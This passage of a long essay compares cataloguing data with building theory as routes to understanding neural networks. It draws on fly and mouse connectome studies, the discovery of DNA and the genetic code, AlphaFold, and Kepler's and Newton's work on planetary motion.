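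Some people have tried to learn more from the wiring by using mathematics. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* mentions an analysis of the worm that "rediscovered" several known circuits. That is encouraging, but people could recognise the circuits only because earlier experimenters had found them. The worm shows that a project can record almost every item of one kind and still miss a lot of what matters. It is poor evidence that complete data are useless, since nobody had complete data.

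### Predicting a fly from its wiring

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes a far bigger connectome, that of one adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and research groups, dedicated teams and volunteers corrected its mistakes. The strong connections mostly match those in an earlier map of part of another fly's brain, where the two overlap.

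Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used earlier, partial maps to build a model of the neurons with which a fly sees motion. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They had to add several assumptions to the wiring:

- Neurons of the same type behave identically, and the same wiring repeats across the eye.
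- Between any two given types, a connection with ten synapses is twice as strong as one with five.
- The chemicals that neurons release and detect show which connections excite and which inhibit.
- A simple equation is good enough for each neuron.
- The circuit's job is to detect motion.

These assumptions, together with the map, reduced well over a million unknown numbers to 734. Lappalainen and colleagues set these by training the model to estimate how things move in short film clips, much as engineers train an artificial network, and used no recordings from flies in the training.

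Lappalainen and colleagues then compared the model's neurons with recordings from 26 earlier studies. For 32 cell types, experimenters already knew whether the cells respond more when light gets brighter or dimmer. The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and focused on the ten that performed the task best. The typical response across these ten was right for all 32 types, and the single best version was right for 30. The model also correctly predicted that cells called T4 and T5 detect motion.

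Accurate predictions required both the map and the task. When the team kept the map but gave the unknown numbers random values, the model still predicted the preference for brighter or dimmer light but did poorly on the direction of motion. When they kept the task but used only a rough map of which types connect to which, the model predicted activity poorly.

Even together, the map and the task left some questions unanswered. One kind of T4 cell responds to upward motion, but in the 50 trained versions it sometimes preferred upward motion, sometimes downward motion, and sometimes neither. The average task errors for these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct versions did best, but only slightly. This is a problem of identifiability, meaning that several explanations fit the evidence almost equally well. A recording of that one cell would show which versions have its preference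 right, and keeping only those versions also corrects the predictions for two types of cell that feed into it.

Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole central brain, about 127,000 neurons, without training it on any task. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives, weighting each connection by its number of synapses, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The model has only one adjustable number, the strength of each synapse's effect.

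Shiu and colleagues turned on the simulated neurons that taste sugar and watched a motor neuron that helps to extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The motor neuron fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the real wiring. They then used the model to predict which of 106 cell types would make a living fly extend its proboscis, and tested the predictions by switching the cells on with light. Ten of the 11 types the model picked worked, as did four of the 95 it did not pick. The predictions were about 95% accurate, but predicting "no" for every type would have scored 87%, because only 14 worked. The ten hits out of 11 are more impressive. Across all 164 predictions they tested, 91% were right, or 84% excluding this experiment.

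Some of the model's correct predictions would have been hard to make just by looking at the map. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate that neuron strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this.

Shiu and colleagues also relied on information that isn't in the wiring. Earlier experiments had identified which neurons taste sugar and which move the proboscis. Software had predicted which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. The model treats all neurons as identical, apart from their connections, and as silent until something activates them. The assumption of silence probably explains one of the model's failures. A neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, perhaps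 by inhibiting another neuron that would otherwise hold the movement back. In the model, that other neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it does nothing.

These results support Kwa's side. Neither team could have made its predictions without an enormous map, and neither had a new theory of the brain. They combined the map with mostly modest facts and rough guesses that others had spent years establishing. But both teams worked on circuits that people already understood fairly well, which let them check their answers. Seung (2024) went further beyond what was already known in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*. He inferred from the wiring that six types of cell help flies see shapes, probably by detecting the angle of edges. He had to assume that cells with their pattern of inputs do that job, and experimenters still have to test his inference.

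### A cubic millimetre of mouse

In 1979 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the way all its neurons are firing. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) came fairly close to getting both in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. They showed videos to one mouse while recording about 75,000 neurons in its visual areas, then cut the same tissue into nearly 28,000 slices and spent six months photographing them. The project, called MICrONS, mapped over 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, although people have corrected the tracing for only some of the neurons.

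With both kinds of data, researchers could ask whether neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect to one another. Earlier studies had suggested that they do. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey et al., 2025) found that this rule holds across layers of the cortex and between visual areas, so the dataset extended an existing idea. The finding is also slight evidence on aysja's question about the neocortex, since you would expect fairly uniform tissue to share wiring rules, though all these areas handle vision.

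To decide which neurons respond to similar things, the researchers used an artificial network that predicts each neuron's response to a video, so they had to assume that its predictions capture what the neuron responds to. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a network of this kind, trained on the MICrONS recordings. It is a useful stand-in for the mouse because researchers can show it any number of videos. But it is also a neural network, so explaining why it makes its predictions is itself an interpretability problem.

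### A worm that walks like a fly

People have since tried connecting brain maps to simulated bodies. In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems said it had put a complete emulation of a fly's brain in a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model was based on the one by Shiu and colleagues, and Eon had not released the new part, which connects the model to the body. By September, after the release of another fly connectome, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run all the way from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned to play along to one piece of music and made little use of what it saw.

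In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) describe a deliberately absurd model in which a simulated worm's nervous system controls a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walks very realistically, although worms have no legs. The trained network could make up for the wrong brain, and Tuthill and colleagues say the model teaches us nothing about either animal.

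Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model too, so the same worry applies. They have a good answer, because they checked individual neurons against recordings they had not used for training, and the predictions got worse when they removed detail from the map. Interpretability researchers face a version of the problem when they use probes, which are small models trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* warns that a flexible enough probe can memorise the answers, whatever the network represents.

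### Is a neural network easier to study than a brain?

A neural network is more like the 6502 than like a brain in that researchers can record all of it, remove any part and run it again. Jonas and Kording's failure is therefore at least as worrying for interpretability as for neuroscience, particularly if the two fields use the same methods. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* argues that interpretability inherited almost all its concepts and methods from neuroscience and older work on artificial networks. Searching for the inputs that most activate a neuron is basically what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did in the visual cortex of cats in 1959. Setting a neuron to zero is much like removing a transistor.

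The lack of noise in artificial networks helps people who gather data. Bae and colleagues showed their mouse the same minute of film ten times in every session to measure how reliably its neurons responded, and an inattentive mouse could spoil the recording. If you give a network the same input twice, you get the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. You can also send identical copies of it to a thousand laboratories. But when data are this easy to get, researchers soon have plenty, and the next batch is likely to add less.

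Easy intervention mostly helps people who already have a hypothesis to test, and does little for those who only record activations. To switch on one cell type at a time, Shiu and colleagues needed specially bred flies for each type. In an artificial neural network, a researcher can set any activation to any value with a line of code and find out within minutes that a hypothesis was wrong. This supports the feedback loops Kwa wanted. It would also help someone doing deconfusion, if they can turn a confusion into a hypothesis about a real network.

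Researchers already know a neural network's wiring, which supports aysja's view. The weights give the strength of each connection and whether it excites or inhibits, which the worm's map left out, and the code gives the rule that each neuron follows. Kwa's neuroscientists want a better scanner because they don't have one, and that preference may be right for their field. Interpretability researchers have had complete recordings from the start and still cannot explain most of what networks do, so their main shortage is probably something else. It could be the software that Kwa mentioned, but whoever writes that software has to decide what it should look for.

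Knowing the training objective helps the conceptual side a little. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished a system's goal, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Lappalainen and colleagues had to assume the fly's goal, but engineers chose a language model's main goal, which is to predict the next token. People therefore know the model's goal and parts, and have to work out the algorithm. But predicting text is a much broader goal than detecting motion, so it rules out far fewer algorithms. A network might learn grammar, arithmetic and some chess to predict text better. The fly models also show that even a narrow goal can leave room for different mechanisms with almost the same error.

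A map of one fly's brain is useful for studying other flies because they share the same types of cell. But two artificial networks that start training from different random weights need not have matching neurons, even if they perform equally well, and companies often replace their models within months. A catalogue of one model's neurons could therefore be nearly useless for studying its successor, while a good concept or method could carry over. Researchers can test how serious this problem is by cataloguing two models separately and measuring how much the catalogues overlap.

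## What does the discovery of DNA and the genetic code show?

Kwa's analogy from biology is a story he heard from David Bau, who studies neural networks at Northeastern University. In Kwa's retelling, which Bird Concept and colleagues include, many people in the 1940s and 1950s tried to work out the basic mysteries of life from first principles. The mathematician John von Neumann designed a machine that could copy itself and reasoned that living things pass on hereditary information digitally so that they can correct errors, but he got no further. Then Francis Crick, Rosalind Franklin and James Watson used X-ray data to find the structure of DNA. According to Kwa, nearly all progress in biochemistry since then has been empirical.

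aysja replied that the story leaves out the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who had argued in 1944 that the hereditary molecule must be an "aperiodic crystal". On aysja's account, Watson and Crick credited him with ideas that guided their search.

### A machine that copies itself

Von Neumann worked out more by reasoning alone than the story suggests. A machine that builds a copy of itself seems to need a full description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. In a 1948 lecture, he avoided this regress with a separate tape of instructions that the machine uses in two ways. One part follows the tape to build a new machine, and another copies the tape without interpreting it and puts the copy into the new machine. The tape therefore has to describe only the machine, not itself.

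Cells do much the same. They use DNA as instructions for making proteins, and they also copy it letter by letter without interpreting it. Schrödinger had confused the two jobs by calling the chromosomes the architect's plan and the builder's craft in one. The biologist Sydney Brenner discussed the mistake in a Web of Stories interview segment titled "Schrödinger wrong, von Neumann right".

But Watson and Crick do not seem to have used von Neumann's argument, and it would not have helped them much. It applies equally to a tape made of paper, protein or DNA, so a chemist could not have used it to identify which molecule to study.

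### Schrödinger's reasoning

In *What is Life?*, Schrödinger started from the fact that heat constantly knocks atoms about, so physicists usually find orderly behaviour only by averaging over enormous numbers of them. If you expect 100 molecules in a sample, the actual number will typically be off by about 10, the square root of 100, or 10 percent. For a million, the typical error is about 1,000, or a tenth of a percent. Schrödinger thought a gene had no more than about a million atoms, too few for averaging to make it reliable. Yet inherited traits can persist for centuries, like the protruding lower jaw in portraits of the Habsburgs, an example of Schrödinger's that *What Is Life? Revisited* (Nicholson, 2025) recounts.

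His answer was that a gene is a single large molecule. To rearrange its atoms, heat has to deliver enough energy in one place to get them over a barrier. The average wait is

t = τe^(W/kT)

where W is the height of the barrier, kT is roughly the average heat energy of an atom, and τ is a tiny fraction of a second. The exponential makes a huge difference. In the chapter *Delbrück's Model Discussed and Tested*, Schrödinger gives a wait of a tenth of a second when W is 30 times kT, 16 months when it is 50 times, and 30,000 years when it is 60 times. Chemists already knew of barriers this high in ordinary molecules. A gene could therefore last for centuries and still, very occasionally, jump to a new arrangement, which would be a mutation.

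The molecule also has to carry a plan for a whole organism, so its structure can't just repeat. Schrödinger compares an ordinary crystal to wallpaper and the hereditary molecule to a Raphael tapestry. A few kinds of unit are enough if their order can vary. With the dot and dash of Morse code, groups of up to four signs give 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 possibilities. With a third sign and groups of up to ten, there are 88,572.

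aysja called this reasoning from first principles, but it relied on experiments. Discover's *Genes Before DNA* traces Schrödinger's picture of the gene to a 1935 paper by three scientists, who concluded that a gene is about the size of a molecule and that a mutation changes one of its chemical bonds. Some of the evidence came from fruit flies under X-rays. Their mutations increased in proportion to the dose, which suggested that a single hit was enough to cause one. The biologist Max Perutz was harsher about the book's originality. Hargittai, in *Aperiodic crystal*, quotes his verdict that "what was true in his book was not original", and that most of the rest was already known to be false.

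Another commenter on LessWrong objected that aysja's argument is wrong because DNA isn't crystallised inside cells. The objection is fair against aysja's short version, which says a stable molecule has to be a crystal. Schrödinger used the word "crystal" much more broadly. He counted molecules, solids and crystals as the same kind of thing because the same sort of force holds their atoms together, and DNA fits that definition. He added in a footnote that a gene may be highly flexible, since a thin copper wire is too.

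But Schrödinger's argument, which attributed the gene's permanence to the strength of its bonds, left out repair by the cell. Chemical accidents damage the DNA in each human cell thousands of times a day, and enzymes fix most of the damage, often using the intact strand as a guide. A less durable molecule could therefore carry heredity if the cell kept repairing it.

### What Watson and Crick said they owed him

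On 12 August 1953, a few months after publishing the structure of DNA, Crick wrote to Schrödinger. According to the text in *Schrödinger's What is Life?*, he said that he and Watson had been discussing how they entered molecular biology and found that "we had both been influenced by your little book". He added that "aperiodic crystal" was starting to look like an apt term. Nicholson collects similar statements from both men. Watson said the book "polarized" him toward finding out the secret of the gene. Crick wrote in 1965 that it conveyed that molecular explanations were just around the corner, and attracted people who might otherwise never have entered biology.

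These statements mostly explain why people chose the field, so they are weak evidence that the aperiodic crystal guided the search once they were in it. Cobb (2015) makes a similar distinction about the later race to crack the genetic code. Historians still argue over whether the book influenced that race, but it certainly inspired Watson, Crick and their colleague Maurice Wilkins to bring physics to biology.

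The idea could even have led people away from DNA. Hargittai explains that chemists in 1944 thought DNA was uniformly repetitive, so anyone who believed them and accepted Schrödinger's criterion would have ruled it out. aysja suspected that the idea made the search faster, since many biologists thought the hereditary molecule was a protein, but Nicholson points out that Schrödinger thought so too.

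In *The power of theory in the life sciences*, Fine, Creeggan and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim than aysja. They accept that X-ray experiments were critical, but say that discovering the double helix would not have been possible without an earlier shift towards thinking about molecules that carry information. That shift probably helped, especially by bringing in physicists. But "not possible" seems too strong, since the American chemist Linus Pauling had been studying large biological molecules since the 1930s and came close to finding the structure with a different approach.

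### From 1944 to 1953

The main steps after Schrödinger's book were a mixture of concepts and measurements:

- 1944, measurement. Oswald Avery and two colleagues extracted a substance from deadly pneumonia bacteria that turned harmless ones deadly, along with their descendants. Their tests indicated that it was DNA.
- About 1950, measurement. Erwin Chargaff compared the amounts of DNA's four bases, the units that biologists abbreviate as A, C, G and T. The proportions varied between species, so DNA could not simply repeat all four in order. But the amount of A was always close to the amount of T, and C was close to G.
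- 1951, concept. Pauling and his colleagues worked out one way that protein chains coil, by building models that respected the known lengths and angles of chemical bonds.
- 1952, measurement. Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling took an unusually clear X-ray image of DNA. The pattern indicated a helix that makes a full turn every 3.4 nanometres, with ten bases stacked along each turn.
- Early 1953, concept. Pauling and Robert Corey proposed that DNA has three strands, with the phosphate groups in the middle. They were wrong.
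- Early 1953, both. Watson and Crick built a model with two strands and the phosphates on the outside.

Watson and Crick did almost none of the measuring, and they saw some of Franklin's results without her knowledge. Watson was trying to fit cardboard cut-outs of the bases together when a colleague, Jerry Donohue, told him that the textbooks drew the bases in the wrong chemical form. With the right shapes, A paired with T had the same width as C paired with G. The pairing explained Chargaff's ratios. It also suggested how a cell copies its genes, because each strand determines the other.

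Pauling had more or less invented the model-building method, and his X-ray pictures were older and blurrier than Franklin's. But he also made a mistake in basic chemistry, so his failure isn't a clean test of concepts without data. The phosphates in his model held on to hydrogen atoms that they would lose in water, so his nucleic acid wasn't an acid. Either a second look at his own theory or a better picture might have stopped him.

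Watson and Crick's own first attempt is a cleaner comparison, because the same two people later succeeded with much the same method. In 1951 they also built a model with three strands and the phosphates inside, and Franklin saw almost at once that it left no room for the water she had measured. The main difference when they succeeded fifteen months later was that they had more information, including Franklin's new measurements, Chargaff's ratios and Donohue's correction.

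That supports Kwa, although people still had to interpret the measurements. Chargaff had his ratios for about three years without concluding that the bases form pairs. Franklin had worked out by late February 1953 that DNA has two strands, but she had not found the pairing either. It took somebody trying to build a model of the whole molecule to see what the ratios meant.

Watson and Crick also needed only a couple of distances, two ratios, the water content and the shapes of four small molecules. Chemists and crystallographers had gathered these data while asking what DNA is made of and how it fits together. So the discovery is good evidence for the empirical feedback loops that Kwa wanted, but hardly any for cataloguing at scale.

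### The code that gave exactly twenty

The structure raised a new question about proteins, which are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid: how does the order of four bases determine the order of the amino acids? According to *The Roots of Bioinformatics*, one of the first responses to the 1953 paper was a letter from the physicist George Gamow, whom Watson and Crick had never met.

Gamow proposed that amino acids fit into diamond-shaped hollows along the helix. Each hollow has four bases at its corners, with a pair across the middle, one base above and one below. There are two kinds of pair, and ten ways to choose the other two bases if you ignore which is on top, so there are 2 × 10 = 20 kinds of hollow. But neighbouring hollows share bases, so many amino acids could not sit next to each other under his scheme, including some that chemists had already found side by side in real proteins.

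In 1957 Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel published a more elegant idea. If the cell reads bases two at a time, there are only 16 combinations, which is too few. If it reads three at a time there are 64, which seemed too many. The cell also has to know where each group of three begins, since a long chain of bases has no commas. They suggested that only some triplets mean anything, and that a cell which starts reading in the wrong place finds only meaningless ones. The number of allowed triplets follows from this. (The cell makes proteins from a working copy of DNA called RNA, which has U in place of T.)

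1. AAA can't be allowed. In AAAAAA, a cell that starts one letter late still reads AAA. The same goes for CCC, GGG and UUU, which leaves 60 triplets.
2. If ACG is allowed, then ACGACG contains CGA and GAC out of step, so neither of those can be. At most one triplet from each set of three rotations survives, and the 60 triplets form 20 such sets. There can be no more than 20 allowed triplets.
3. You can actually reach 20. Rank the letters A, C, G, U from lowest to highest, and allow a triplet when its middle letter is higher than its first and at least as high as its third. There are 2 such triplets with C in the middle, 6 with G and 12 with U.

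The last step holds for any two allowed triplets placed side by side. The triplet that starts at the second letter breaks the rule because its first two letters do not rise, and the one that starts at the third letter breaks it because its last two letters do.

Crick and his colleagues warned that their assumptions were too shaky for much confidence in the idea. But a simple and plausible requirement had produced exactly the right number, and many biologists believed the idea for several years.

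In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, at the National Institutes of Health, made artificial RNA containing only U. They added it to the contents of broken-up bacteria, which can still make proteins, and tested the amino acids using radioactive labels. The extract produced long chains of a single amino acid, phenylalanine. UUU, which the comma-free code forbids, therefore stands for phenylalanine.

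By 1966 experimenters had filled in the whole table. Sixty-one triplets stand for amino acids and three mark the end of a protein. Leucine has six triplets and most other amino acids have at least two. No marker separates one triplet from the next, so the cell finds the boundaries by starting at a particular triplet and counting in threes.

Gamow and Crick each derived the number 20 from a neat argument, but both codes were wrong. Everyone already knew the answer was 20, so a theorist who got 19 or 23 would have kept looking. A match found that way is a bit like the chance correlations among 10,000 neurons, and it needs the same kind of new test. The comma-free code did at least make a testable prediction, and one experiment refuted it.

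Other concepts were more useful. In 1955 Crick proposed that small adaptor molecules carry each amino acid to its place on the chain, and biochemists soon found them. Nirenberg and Matthaei also needed the idea that RNA carries instructions, since without it they would have had little reason to add a chain of U's. They did not need to know what the instructions were. Once people had a sensible question and a way to answer it by experiment, another experiment was worth much more than further reasoning about the code.

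Crick later suggested that the genetic code is partly a "frozen accident" that early organisms could no longer change without ruining their proteins. If he was right, nobody could have derived the whole code by reasoning alone. Parts of a trained neural network may be similar. The random starting weights could determine which neuron does which job, so researchers would have to examine the network to find out, even if they had an excellent theory of why that job is necessary.

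### Does medicine lack a theory?

aysja didn't accept that empirical biochemistry had succeeded as well as we might hope. Biologists still can't cure cancer or ageing, define life, or say why our arms come out basically the same length. aysja's guess was that this is precisely because they lack theory, and that hardly any of them are looking for one. Young biologists at elite universities say that biology is just chemistry, which is just physics. aysja pointed out that someone who believed this would never have expected natural selection.

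The arms are the best of these examples. One commenter thought the answer was obvious, since both arms follow the same construction plan. Another replied that a real explanation would let you build an animal whose left limbs are two inches longer than its right ones. That is a useful test of whether an explanation has any content, and the first commenter's answer fails it.

Kwa's argument is the more convincing one on cancer. He wrote that biologists know the basic mechanisms and know that they vary. They have catalogued dozens of cancer-causing genes of about seven types, and about as many ways that organisms defend themselves. The treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia fits his account. In 1960 two researchers in Philadelphia noticed an unusually small chromosome in patients' cells. Others found that it results from a swap between two chromosomes, which joins two genes into one that keeps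 the cell dividing. Chemists then developed imatinib, a drug that blocks the protein made from the joined gene, and most patients now live for many years. None of these researchers had a unified theory of cancer, but they did use the concept that a damaged gene can make a cell multiply, which biologists had to establish first.

Most cancers have many such faults and have been much harder to treat. We can't tell from the record of treatments so far whether these cancers are just complicated or whether biologists haven't yet found the principle that would make them look simple.

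Kwa also used biology to argue about goals. He said that theory never got us near designing artificial bacteria whose descendants can survive only on, say, cellulose, so it probably won't get us far in designing artificial agents that only ever want one thing. In 2015 two American teams came fairly close to making such bacteria. They reassigned one of the three stop triplets to an amino acid that doesn't occur in nature, and altered essential proteins so that the bacteria die without that amino acid. The teams relied on the experimental table of triplets and on the concept of a code whose entries an engineer can reassign. So Kwa was right that theory alone isn't enough, but it is hard to imagine the design without it.

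Fine and colleagues agree with aysja about modern biology. They argue that cataloguing cells and predicting measurements accurately are different from understanding how molecules produce a working cell, and that no atlas can cover more than a small fraction of a cell's possible states. But they also cite modelling by Marina Dubova and others in which scientists who choose experiments to test their current theory fixate on it and do worse than scientists who explore. When researchers barely understand the structure of their data, an early theory may lead them to focus on whatever is easiest to explain.

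### Learning the shapes of proteins

Protein structure prediction is the best evidence that data can produce results without a simple theory. In the 1960s Christian Anfinsen showed that some proteins fold back into shape on their own after a chemist unravels them, so their amino acid sequence must determine their shape. For decades researchers tried to calculate protein shapes from the physics of atoms, but they had limited success with larger proteins.

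Meanwhile, experimenters had been adding the protein structures they measured to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. The archive held about 170,000 structures by 2020, when DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a protein structure prediction contest. The organisers give contestants the sequences of proteins whose structures have been measured but not yet published, so nobody can train on the answers. AlphaFold 2's median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental results.

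AlphaFold's designers built in a lot of biological knowledge, but some of it turned out to be unnecessary. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, was trained without a penalty for impossible bond geometry, because the network could learn most of the correct geometry from examples. It still produced some mirror-image errors, which its designers had to check for. This is evidence against the view that people must always supply such knowledge themselves.

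The archive limits AlphaFold's success. Most of its entries came from X-ray crystallography, which works on proteins that hold a fixed shape in a crystal. Nicholson points out that many proteins have no single ordered shape, and most of the others switch between several. He thinks Schrödinger's emphasis on rigidity encouraged biologists to see proteins as fixed machines, and that crystallography seemed to confirm this view. If he is right, biologists spent decades collecting excellent data about the proteins that fit their concept, and AlphaFold's designers inherited that selection.

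AlphaFold also predicts the final shape without explaining how the chain folds into it. That may not matter to a chemist who needs the shape to design a drug, but it matters more in interpretability, where researchers are looking for that kind of explanation.

The archive also differs from a catalogue of activations in a more basic way, because each entry pairs a sequence with a measured shape. AlphaFold's designers could therefore train on the right answers, and CASP's organisers could score the predictions. If a laboratory records a hundred million activations, nobody can label each one with its correct explanation. Researchers could instead label them with something measurable, such as how the output changes when they set a neuron to zero, and learn to predict that from large amounts of data. They would first have to decide that predicting such changes is a good enough substitute for understanding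 the network. Anfinsen's experiments had given protein researchers a reason to think that sequence and shape were the right things to pair.

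## What do astronomy and physics show?

Astronomy is the standard example of data coming before theory. Tycho Brahe spent decades measuring the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler worked out the shapes of their orbits from Tycho's data, and Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with gravity. The physicist Ziming Liu applies this sequence to AI in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts* (2025). He thinks AI research is mostly still at Tycho's stage, so it is too early to talk about a Newtonian mechanics of AI. He considers even the observation primitive because most people only tune a handful of performance scores.

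Tycho and Kepler both started with ideas about the planets, and Kepler could not have used Tycho's figures without his own ideas. Kwa would have a very good case if the ideas had come last.

### Eight arcminutes

Tycho came about as close to measurement at scale as anyone did in the sixteenth century. He worked without a telescope, but Kuhn estimates in *The Copernican Revolution* that his planetary positions were reliable to about 4 arcminutes, more than twice as accurate as the best ancient ones. (An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 30 arcminutes across.) Tycho also observed the planets regularly as they moved, while earlier astronomers had waited for them to reach favourable positions.

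Tycho had theoretical reasons for some of his observations. He believed that the other planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth. In Ptolemy's system Mars never comes closer to Earth than the Sun does, but in Tycho's system and Copernicus's Sun-centred one, it does. Gingerich's *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it* describes Tycho's plan to test this by measuring Mars's position soon after sunset and again shortly before sunrise. Mars should shift against the stars between the two measurements, and the shift should be larger the closer Mars is. Tycho could not have settled the question this way because the shift is too small to detect with the naked eye. Kepler later used Tycho's observations of Mars to answer a different question.

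Kuhn has a better example of how ideas affect what people bother to measure. When a new star appeared in 1572, the astronomer Michael Maestlin needed only a piece of thread to work out that it was farther away than the Moon, in a region where nothing was thought to change. People could have made such observations at any time since antiquity. Kuhn thinks they finally made them, and understood the results, because Copernicus had changed prevailing opinion.

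Kepler took over the problem of Mars after Tycho died in 1601. The website Kepler's Discovery, in *Kepler's "Vicarious Hypothesis"*, reconstructs how he came to reject the traditional kind of orbit:

1. He assumed that Mars moves on a circle with the Sun off-centre, and that it would appear to move at a constant rate from another point, the equant. Ptolemy had put the centre of the circle exactly halfway between the two points, but Kepler let the observations decide.
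2. He fitted the model to four observations by trial and error, going through the whole procedure at least seventy times.
3. He tested it on twelve observations, including eight he had not used for the fit. The predicted directions were never wrong by more than about 2 arcminutes.
4. He then worked out the distance between Mars and the Sun separately, and found that the model had it wrong.
5. Moving the centre to Ptolemy's halfway point roughly fixed the distances, but some directions were now wrong by 8 arcminutes.

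Ptolemy did not claim to measure to better than 10 arcminutes, so he would have had no reason to worry about a discrepancy of 8. Kepler trusted Tycho's figures and concluded that he had to abandon the circle, the equant or both. He wrote that these eight minutes would "have led the way to the reformation of all of astronomy".

This is strong evidence for the value of accurate data, but step 3 also shows that having a lot of data may not be enough. Kepler's first model passed a test on held-out observations and still put Mars in the wrong place. More observations of the same kind would probably have kept confirming the model. He found the error by measuring something else.

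### What Kepler brought with him

Kepler was already convinced that the Earth is an ordinary planet and that the Sun drives all the planets. Copernicus had drawn the planes of the orbits through the centre of the Earth's orbit. Kepler insisted that they pass through the Sun, and this change alone improved predictions of how far north and south the planets move. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 25* (Diagonal Argument, 2026) adds that Kepler's ideas about the Sun's force led him to study the Earth's orbit, which he needed to know because Tycho had observed Mars from a moving Earth.

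Kepler also needed a rule for how fast a planet moves. Kuhn explains that astronomers could not work out an orbit from naked-eye observations without one, since an orbit's shape doesn't tell you where on it the planet will be on a given night. Kepler got his rule from a physical guess that the Sun sends out rays that push the planets along. He assumed the rays spread only within the plane of the orbits, so at twice the distance half as many would hit a planet, and it would move half as fast.

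The rule is right for one planet at its nearest and farthest points from the Sun, and slightly wrong in between. Kepler also stated a version that is right everywhere, that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. This is now called his second law. He used the two versions interchangeably. With a rule for speed, he could test one orbit after another against Tycho's figures until he arrived at an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which became his first law. The ellipse for Mars is less than half a percent narrower than it is long, so he probably could not have found it with ancient data.

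Kepler's guess about the rays was wrong. If it held across planets, Mars, which is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, would move at 66% of the Earth's speed. It actually moves at about 81%, and Kepler had to add assumptions about how much matter each planet contains to make the idea fit. The false theory still led him to two true laws, which is consistent with the conclusion that gathering data needs little more than a rough guess.

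Kepler's other guesses led nowhere. There are exactly five regular solids, such as the cube, and he fitted them between the spheres of the six known planets to explain why there were six. He still held a version of this idea in 1619. It resembles the proposed genetic code that gave exactly twenty amino acids. Kuhn points out that the same faith in mathematical harmony led Kepler to both the laws we keep and the ones we have dropped, so that faith alone can't explain his successes.

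The story itself also warrants some caution, since it comes largely from Kepler's 1609 book. According to Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 18* (2025), historians have found that the book is a carefully rewritten argument, although it reads like a diary of discovery.

### From the third law to gravity

In 1619 Kepler published a third law, which compares planets with one another. The square of the time a planet takes to go round the Sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance. If you measure in years and in astronomical units (the Earth's distance from the Sun), the two numbers should be equal. Mars is 1.524 units away and takes 1.881 years:

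- distance cubed: 1.524 × 1.524 × 1.524 = 3.540
- time squared: 1.881 × 1.881 = 3.538

Jupiter is 5.203 times as far from the Sun as Earth is and takes 11.862 years to orbit. The cube of its distance and the square of its period are both about 141. The law also held for new data, the moons of Jupiter. Europa is 1.591 times as far from Jupiter as Io is and takes 2.007 times as long to orbit. The cube of the distance ratio and the square of the period ratio are both about 4.03.

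Kuhn notes that astronomers already had the distances and times, so here Kepler really did search a table for a regularity and find one. He had no correct explanation for it. (Scaling laws, which relate a language model's error to its size and training data, may be a counterpart in machine learning.) Today the next step takes four lines, at least for circular orbits:

1. A planet that goes round a circle of radius r in time T has speed v = 2πr/T.
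2. To stay on the circle it has to accelerate towards the centre by a = v²/r = 4π²r/T².
3. By the third law, T² = kr³, with the same k for every planet.
4. So a = 4π²r/(kr³) = (4π²/k) × 1/r².

The Sun's pull on each kilogram of a planet is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the planet's distance from the Sun. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its acceleration is 1/1.524², or 43%, of the Earth's.

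Kepler could have done the algebra, but step 2 would have made no sense to him. He thought that a planet stops unless something pushes it along, and he used the word "inertia" for this tendency to stop. Newton needed several concepts that nobody could read off the table:

- Inertia in the modern sense. A moving body carries on in a straight line at the same speed unless a force acts on it, so a planet needs no push along its orbit.
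- Centripetal force, which Newton, in *Philosophiae naturalis principia mathematica*, defines as a force that draws bodies towards a point. It bends the straight path into an orbit.
- A measure of that bending, v²/r. Newton and Christiaan Huygens each worked this out, and Huygens published it in 1673.
- Universal gravitation, the idea that the force on the planets also makes an apple fall, and that every piece of matter pulls on every other.

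The dates suggest that progress was held up by missing concepts. Kepler published his third law in 1619, and Huygens published his formula for centrifugal force in 1673. More positions of Mars would hardly have helped in the years between. By 1684 Robert Hooke, Christopher Wren and Edmond Halley had also arrived at the inverse-square law, but none of them could prove, as Newton did, that it produces ellipses.

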